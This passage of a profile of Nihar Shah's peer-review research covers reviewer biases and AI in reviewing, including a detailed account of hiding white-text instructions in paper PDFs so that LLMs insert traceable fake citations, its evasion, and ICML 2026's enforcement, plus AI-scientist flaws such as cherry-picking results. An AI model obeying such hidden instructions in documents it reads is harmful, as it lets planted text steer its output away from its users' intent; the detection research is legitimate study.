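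Giving weight to an earlier rejection may not be a bias, since the rejection is some evidence about the paper and a student reviewer who is unsure might sensibly consider it. But acceptance depends a good deal on which reviewers a paper happens to get. If later reviewers defer to earlier ones, a paper that was unlucky in its first reviewers is also at a disadvantage when it is resubmitted.

The result may not hold for experienced reviewers, because it comes from novices in a mock review that did not decide whether any paper was accepted. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge this, but they estimate that about 35% of ICML 2020's reviewers were fairly junior, and each submission had at least one of them. The students also had a reason to take care, because they were competing for a place at ICML. The researchers suggest that organisers could hide a paper's history from reviewers until the reviewers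 have formed their own opinions.

That is harder when the history is public. OpenReview lets conferences publish rejected submissions along with their reviews, and the deep-learning conference ICLR has done so since 2017. Vishisht Rao, Justin Payan, Andrew McCallum and Shah later surveyed researchers in the field about open reviewing and reported the results in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (2025). The 2020 trial is evidence that this concern has some basis, at least with junior reviewers.

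### Citing the reviewer

Authors sometimes pad their reference lists with the work of people who might review their papers. Stelmakh and Charvi Rastogi, also at Carnegie Mellon, were joint first authors of *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022), which examined whether this helps. The team used reviews from ICML 2020 and the 2021 conference on Economics and Computation (EC), where co-author Federico Echenique was a programme chair.

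They couldn't randomize anything here, because authors choose their own references. A simple comparison of scores from cited and uncited reviewers would mislead, since good papers may cite more of the relevant experts, and experts may be more generous or more severe than other people. The team therefore assumed that a score has this form:

score = α₀ + α₁ × quality + α₂ × expertise + α₃ × preference + α₄ × seniority + α* × citation + noise

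Here "preference" is how much the reviewer wanted the paper, and "citation" is 1 if the paper cites the reviewer and 0 if not. Nobody can observe a paper's quality. But if one cited and one uncited reviewer score the same paper, subtracting one score from the other removes quality from the equation:

difference in scores = α₂ × (difference in expertise) + α₃ × (difference in preference) + α₄ × (difference in seniority) + α* + noise

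The conferences had data on reviewers' expertise, preference and seniority, so the team could estimate α*, the bonus for citing a reviewer. For ICML, they also ran a check without the formula, comparing only cited and uncited reviewers of the same paper who matched on all three characteristics. This left far fewer reviews.

| Analysis | Papers | Reviewers | Bonus for a citation | 95% confidence interval |
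|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC 2021, formula | 283 | 152 | 0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML 2020, formula | 1,031 | 1,565 | 0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML 2020, matched reviewers | 60 | 115 | 0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

An extra point from one reviewer improved a paper's place in the ranking by 11% on average, so a bonus of 0.23 points would improve it by about 2 or 3%. That is a small gain for any one paper, but trying for it takes an author little effort.

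Uncited reviewers might also look harsh because some papers deserve a lower score for ignoring their relevant work. The team read the reviews for such complaints and found only three valid ones among 110 flagged reviews at EC. In the larger ICML analysis, the team kept these cases and estimated that they made up about 5% of the reviews by uncited reviewers.

Cited reviewers may still differ from other reviewers in some way the data don't capture. People who have spent years on a problem may honestly think more highly of papers about it, and bids and expertise ratings measure that only roughly. Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that their study is observational, but reply that they used all the information that conferences routinely collect about a reviewer's competence. The three estimates agree in direction, which makes a real bonus likely, but none of them rules out these unmeasured differences.

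### Names in the discussion

Reviewers of the same paper can often see one another's names while they discuss it. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hiding these names at the 2022 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Shah was the senior author, and Kun Zhang, one of the programme chairs, was a co-author. The team randomly divided both papers and reviewers into two groups and hid the names in one. After withdrawals, 322 papers had anonymous discussions and 310 had named ones, with 289 reviewers in each group.

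To measure influence, the team took the papers with both senior and junior reviewers, 242 in each group, and checked whose original score was closest to the final decision. A senior reviewer alone had the closest score for 50% of papers when names were visible and 40% when they were hidden. If names made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The team tested several questions at once, so this evidence is only suggestive. They call the extra influence "undue", but without a true measure of each paper's merit, nobody can rule out that the senior reviewers were right more often.

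Reviewers also posted slightly more in discussions when their names were hidden, averaging 0.53 posts per reviewer per paper, compared with 0.46 when names were shown. Almost all of the increase came from senior reviewers, even though people usually worry that visible names keep junior reviewers quiet.

Some organisers had feared that anonymity would make reviewers rude. The team had a large language model rate the politeness of all 1,125 posts from 1 to 5. Posts averaged 3.73 with names hidden and 3.71 with names shown. A randomly chosen named post was more polite than an anonymous one 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With this many posts, the margin of error is roughly 3 or 4 percentage points, so the trial could have missed only a small effect. However, area chairs could see every reviewer's name in both groups, which may have kept people civil.

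The survey that went with the trial is weaker evidence. It found no significant difference in how comfortable reviewers felt, but only 132 answered those questions, so it could detect only fairly large differences. Of the 167 people who answered a question about dishonesty, 12 said they had come across it because reviewers could see one another's names, nearly always at another venue. Rastogi and colleagues accept that respondents may not be typical, but note that response rates of around 20% are common in computer science.

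### Sticking to a first score

At NIPS 2016, reviewers changed few scores after reading the authors' replies. One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a first estimate and adjust it too little. No conference could test this cleanly, because organisers can't control how good a paper is or how well its authors answer criticism. Ryan Liu, Steven Jecmen, Shah and others therefore simulated the review process in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023). They wrote a fake paper whose main result was an animated graph, and recruited 108 computer scientists, nearly all PhD students, to review it on video calls.

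Half of the participants saw the working graph, and the rest saw it frozen on its first frame, where the result looked much weaker. After this second group had finished their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise. The experimenter blamed the software because a reviewer might fairly penalise authors for their own mistake.

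The frozen graph lowered the overall score from 6.0 to 5.5 out of 10, and the score for the paper's evidence from 2.4 to 1.9 out of 4. After the correction, the scores rose to 5.9 and 2.4, close to those given without the frozen graph, and the team found no significant anchoring.

The team had planned the trial to detect a gap of 0.25 points in the overall score, but scores varied more than they expected. With that much variation and 54 people in each group, a standard calculation suggests that the trial could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.7 points or more. The frozen graph had lowered the overall score by only half a point, so even complete anchoring could easily have gone undetected in those scores. The scores for evidence do make it unlikely that reviewers ignored the correction altogether, but a partial effect remains possible. The reviewers also had no colleagues watching and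 no authors to argue with, and Liu and colleagues accept that people may defend a first opinion harder in public.

### What conferences did with the results

Stelmakh states in his CV that ICML, NeurIPS, EC and other conferences have used his research, and that it improved the experience of more than 10,000 researchers. The clearest example is PeerReview4All, which is an assignment algorithm rather than a finding from a trial. It protects the paper with the worst-matched reviewers. ICML 2020 used it, and Stelmakh reports that it made the assignment 15–30% fairer without reducing overall similarity. The novice-reviewer experiment gave ICML 52 extra reviewers that year, but its selection process took two to four days of the workflow chair's time, and Stelmakh and colleagues say it needs more automation before a conference could use it on a large scale.

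There seems to be no public evidence that the other results led any conference to change a rule. AAAI 2021 and IJCAI 2022, both general AI conferences, were already hiding reviewers' names from each other before Rastogi and colleagues published their trial of that rule. A trial can change policy, however. In 2017 Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin reported that reviewers at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, favoured famous researchers and institutions when they could see authors' names. WSDM then began hiding authors' names from reviewers.

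## What has he done and said about AI in reviewing and research?

The trials on human reviewers measured what sways their judgment, but not whether they notice that a paper is wrong. Between 2022 and 2024, Shah tested whether they do at a leading AI conference, working with its programme chairs. Slides on the NeurIPS website describe the design. His team wrote one paper and made three variants of it. In the main text of each, they put a major error in something the paper claimed as a key contribution. The conference's ordinary review process produced 79 reviews.

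Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that only one of the 79 reviews identified a planted error. Shah gave a breakdown in an October 2025 talk at Johns Hopkins University, which the student newspaper covered. According to Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, 54 reviewers made no comment on the faulty part, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it looked "really fishy". That leaves five reviewers unaccounted for. The breakdown is less certain than the total, because of this gap and because Makkuni describes three different papers instead of three variants of one.

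Shah also found no correlation between the quality of the reviews, judged by objective criteria such as the absence of false claims, and how confident and expert the reviewers said they were. This raises doubts about his group's study of assignment policies, which relied mainly on reviewers' ratings of their own expertise. But all 79 reviews were of versions of a single paper, and Shah's slides list generalizability as an important limitation.

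### Early tests of GPT-4

Shah gave the same task to GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) that OpenAI released in 2023. In the talk, he said the model caught the most obvious error on every run. It caught a less obvious error only when the prompt directed it to the right part of the paper, and a user who can write that prompt already suspects where the problem is.

In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) had tried GPT-4 on three other tasks. For one of them, they wrote 13 short computer science papers with an error in each, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. That count is generous, because GPT-4 had nine attempts at each paper and needed only one success. The six papers where it failed all left out the full proof, so finding the error required outside knowledge that the claim was false. Eight other models found no errors.

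GPT-4 also checked authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist, which asks whether a paper meets the conference's standards. It was right in 86.6% of 119 cases, as were the authors, who had answered "yes" every time. GPT-4 was still somewhat useful because it disputed three-quarters of the authors' wrong answers, or about 12 of 16. If every answer was a plain yes or no, it must also have disputed about 12 correct ones.

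The last task was to pick the better abstract in each of ten pairs, which were designed so that one was better. GPT-4 chose wrongly in six pairs, while random guessing would produce five errors on average. Bombastic language led to one of the errors, and a prompt injection, an instruction planted in a text for the model to follow, led to another. Liu and Shah concluded that LLMs could help with specific reviewing tasks but could not yet evaluate whole papers.

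At NeurIPS 2024, Shah and others offered authors a checklist assistant to use before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors volunteered 234 papers. In a survey afterwards, over 70% found the assistant useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52) or too strict (14 of 52). The authors were volunteers describing their own impressions, so the experiment is better evidence that they liked the assistant than that it improved their papers.

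### What newer models can do

Thirteen short papers are too few to tell strong models apart. Shah's group then worked on a much larger test, *FLAWS* (2025), which has 713 errors that LLMs inserted into papers from ICML 2025. The models under test must identify and locate each error. Automation makes the test easy to extend, but nearly all the papers are about AI, and errors that an LLM invents may differ from those that researchers make.

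Others have since run similar tests on newer models. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) covers astrophysics and machine learning.

| Test | AI system | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah, 2023 | GPT-4 | 13, in short computer science papers | 54% |
| Litvak, 2026 | Best single system | 100, in psychology papers | 71% |
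| Litvak, 2026 | All systems together | The same 100 | 93% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Mathematical errors in astrophysics papers | 76% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Mathematical errors in machine learning papers | 91% |

The rows cover different papers and errors, so they don't measure progress exactly, but full-length papers are harder to check than Liu and Shah's short ones. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter a great deal to an author who has to answer them.

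Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared whole reviews, not just error detection, in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). They used 124 manuscripts from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to review drafts before authors send them to a journal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts. GPT-5.5 judged all the pairs, and former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which reviews were written by AI. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

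An AI judge may prefer AI writing, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews that they had rewritten in the AI's style. The human editors are a further check, although people can be misled too, as they were by the padded reviews at NeurIPS 2022. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after an AI review. The service also tells its reviewers to focus on helping the author, not on whether a paper meets a journal's standard, so the comparison provides little evidence about who should decide on acceptance. But for advice to authors, Liu and Shah's "not yet" is out of date.

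### A hidden phrase

Many conferences forbid reviewers to have an LLM write their reviews, however good the reviews are. This rule is hard to enforce because ordinary detectors rely on style. They have trouble distinguishing LLM-written reviews from those an LLM only polished, and they may repeatedly flag the same innocent person whose writing resembles an LLM's.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how organisers can use prompt injection to detect reviews written by LLMs. Vishisht Rao and Shah worked on the method with Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard. In one version, the organisers make a list of 109,989 fake citations by combining 9,999 surnames with the years 2014 to 2024. For each review, they draw one at random and add hidden text to the paper's PDF, for example in white on the white page, with an instruction to begin the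 review with that citation. Someone reading the paper sees nothing unusual, but an LLM that receives the file reads the instruction and usually follows it.

A reviewer who writes without an LLM doesn't know which citation the organisers drew. If the review happens to contain one citation from the list, the chance that it is the drawn one is 1 in 109,989. If it contains three, the chance is 3 in 109,989. The reviewer's style doesn't affect these chances, because only the organisers' draw is random.

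A conference has thousands of reviews to test, so even a small risk for each could add up to several false accusations. The organisers therefore want to limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly accusing even one reviewer. Adding up the chances for all the reviews gives

family-wise error rate ≤ (appearances of listed phrases in all reviews) / (phrases on the list).

Citations from the list appeared about 320 times in 10,022 reviews from the 2021 ICLR conference, held before ChatGPT existed. The limit is therefore 320/109,989, or about 0.3%. If the total is too high, then before checking which phrases they drew, the organisers leave out the reviews and phrases that add most to it.

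With the Bonferroni correction, the usual way to handle many tests, the organisers could never flag anyone. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the correction would allow each of the 10,022 reviews a risk of about one in a million. The smallest possible risk for a review that contains a listed citation is 1 in 109,989, which is too high.

In tests with four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the fake citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average when the instruction was in white text. When the researchers had another LLM paraphrase the reviews, at least 94% kept the citation. They then mixed 100 marked AI reviews with the 10,022 reviews from 2021 and limited the family-wise error rate to 0.1%. The test flagged 92 of the marked reviews and none of the others.

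But a reviewer can evade detection by cutting off the last page, where the researchers had put the instruction. When they moved it to the middle of the paper, it worked less than half the time. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that authors can also use the same trick to ask an LLM for a good review.

### The ICML 2026 rejections

ICML used the method in 2026. Shah was one of the conference's three scientific integrity chairs that year, with Katherine Heller and Weijie Su, according to ICML's *Organizers* page. The conference had two policies on using LLMs in reviewing. The conservative one banned them, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. Everyone under the conservative policy had chosen it or said they would accept either one.

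*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), a post that Shah co-signed in March, describes how the organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid a request in the PDF to include both in the review. A person checked every review that contained both phrases, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one reviewer under the conservative policy at 0.0001.

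They found and deleted 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors whom a submission must list as reviewers for other papers at the same conference. ICML desk-rejected the 497 submissions that had listed them, about 2% of the total.

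The low error rate makes it very unlikely that the organisers accused someone who had not given the file to an LLM. The method doesn't show how much of a review the LLM wrote, and Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews. They also say the method is easy to avoid, especially since people knew about it for almost the whole review period. It mainly catches reviewers who give the PDF to an LLM and copy its answer.

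The test flagged individual reviewers, but rejecting a paper punishes all its authors, including those who followed the rules or reviewed nothing. The other 108 flagged reviewers were not reciprocal reviewers for an active submission, so they lost their reviews but had no paper rejected. A conference has few other ways to make volunteers take a rule seriously, but banning the individual reviewer would spare the co-authors.

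Critics also object to the hidden instructions themselves. NeurIPS used a similar method later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who calls it a trap that "presumes bad faith". Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS asked for the same phrases in every paper, the guarantee Rao and colleagues proved would not apply, because it depends on a separate random draw for each review.

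Shah told The Transmitter that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for ICML's action. In a later ICML survey, some reviewers also praised the method, but several called it "already obsolete" because newer models and reviewers could get round it.

### Rules that reviewers don't follow

The 795 reviews were only about 1.5% of those under the conservative policy, but other evidence points to far more LLM use. In the anonymous survey that Shah co-authored with Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of respondents under the conservative policy said they had used an LLM. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one forbidden use, often blaming their workload or unclear rules. The survey had 1,486 respondents from a committee of nearly 20,000 and excluded those caught by the hidden phrases.

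The permissive policy is even harder to enforce. Reviewers were allowed to give the PDF to an LLM to help them understand it, so a hidden phrase in a review was weak evidence of a violation. The organisers found the phrases in about 2.9% of reviews under this policy and took no action.

Detectors that judge by style don't solve the problem. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Saha and colleagues tested five of them on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classed human reviews polished by an LLM as LLM-written, and at a large conference even a low error rate would mean hundreds of false accusations. A complete ban is easier to define, but Saha and colleagues warn that enforcement would mostly catch careless people and push determined ones to hide their LLM use better. A ban would also deny honest reviewers a tool that saves them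 time.

It isn't clear that the choice of policy changed which papers got in. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, Kim and colleagues randomly moved 10% from the permissive policy to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers they moved and 26.5% of the rest. The margin of error on the difference is roughly two percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, but adjusting for length removed about half of the difference in ratings.

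The trial, however, compared policies rather than reviews with and without AI. Many reviewers broke the conservative policy, and papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. Reviews written entirely by an LLM might still lead to different decisions.

### Research without researchers

"AI scientist" systems go further and do the research as well, from the hypothesis to the finished paper. Shah studied their weaknesses with Ziming Luo and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They looked for four failures and found evidence of all of them:

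- inappropriate benchmark selection, where a system tests its method on unsuitable tasks, such as ones that flatter it;
- data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training and inflates the score;
- metric misuse, where a system picks an unsuitable measure of success;
- post-hoc selection bias, where a system runs many experiments and chooses which to report after seeing the results.

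Readers of the finished paper may be unable to spot these. Suppose a system tries 20 worthless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking like a real improvement. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the paper describes only that method, its conclusion can be wrong even if it describes the experiment accurately.

*May the AI Be with Science* (Shah, 2025), an essay for the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, therefore proposes that journals and conferences require the trace logs and code of automated research with each paper. A trace log records what the system did at each step, so it would show the other 19 attempts. (Makkuni instead describes trace logs as a record of what reviewers do.) Somebody must examine the logs, and Shah suggests that AI could help. The rule would also depend on authors admitting that a system had done the research and handing over a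 complete log.

### His advice to editors and authors

Shah supports using AI in science and thinks it can relieve overloaded reviewers and speed up discovery. In the essay, which he used AI to polish, he says he is more surprised by how many authors don't use it than by how many do.

He wants conferences to give AI only the parts of reviewing where rigorous tests have shown that it works, and to attack their own systems before cheats do. He wants people to stay involved in subjective decisions. A few models dominate the field, and their biases could determine what kind of research gets published. Reviewing also exercises researchers' critical judgment, and experts can tell what their field will find exciting. These arguments mostly don't depend on AI writing worse reviews, so King and Worthington's results don't refute them. Litvak's test suggests that using several models would help catch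 errors, since different systems missed different ones.

In the essay, published six months before the ICML rejections, Shah warned editors who want exclusively human reviews to expect a "cat-and-mouse dynamic" with reviewers who evade detection. He is also sceptical of rules that make authors list every use of AI, including prompts, because the lists would be a burden and nobody could check them. He would rather have authors report how they verified the AI's output, for instance by testing its code and confirming that the references it suggested exist.
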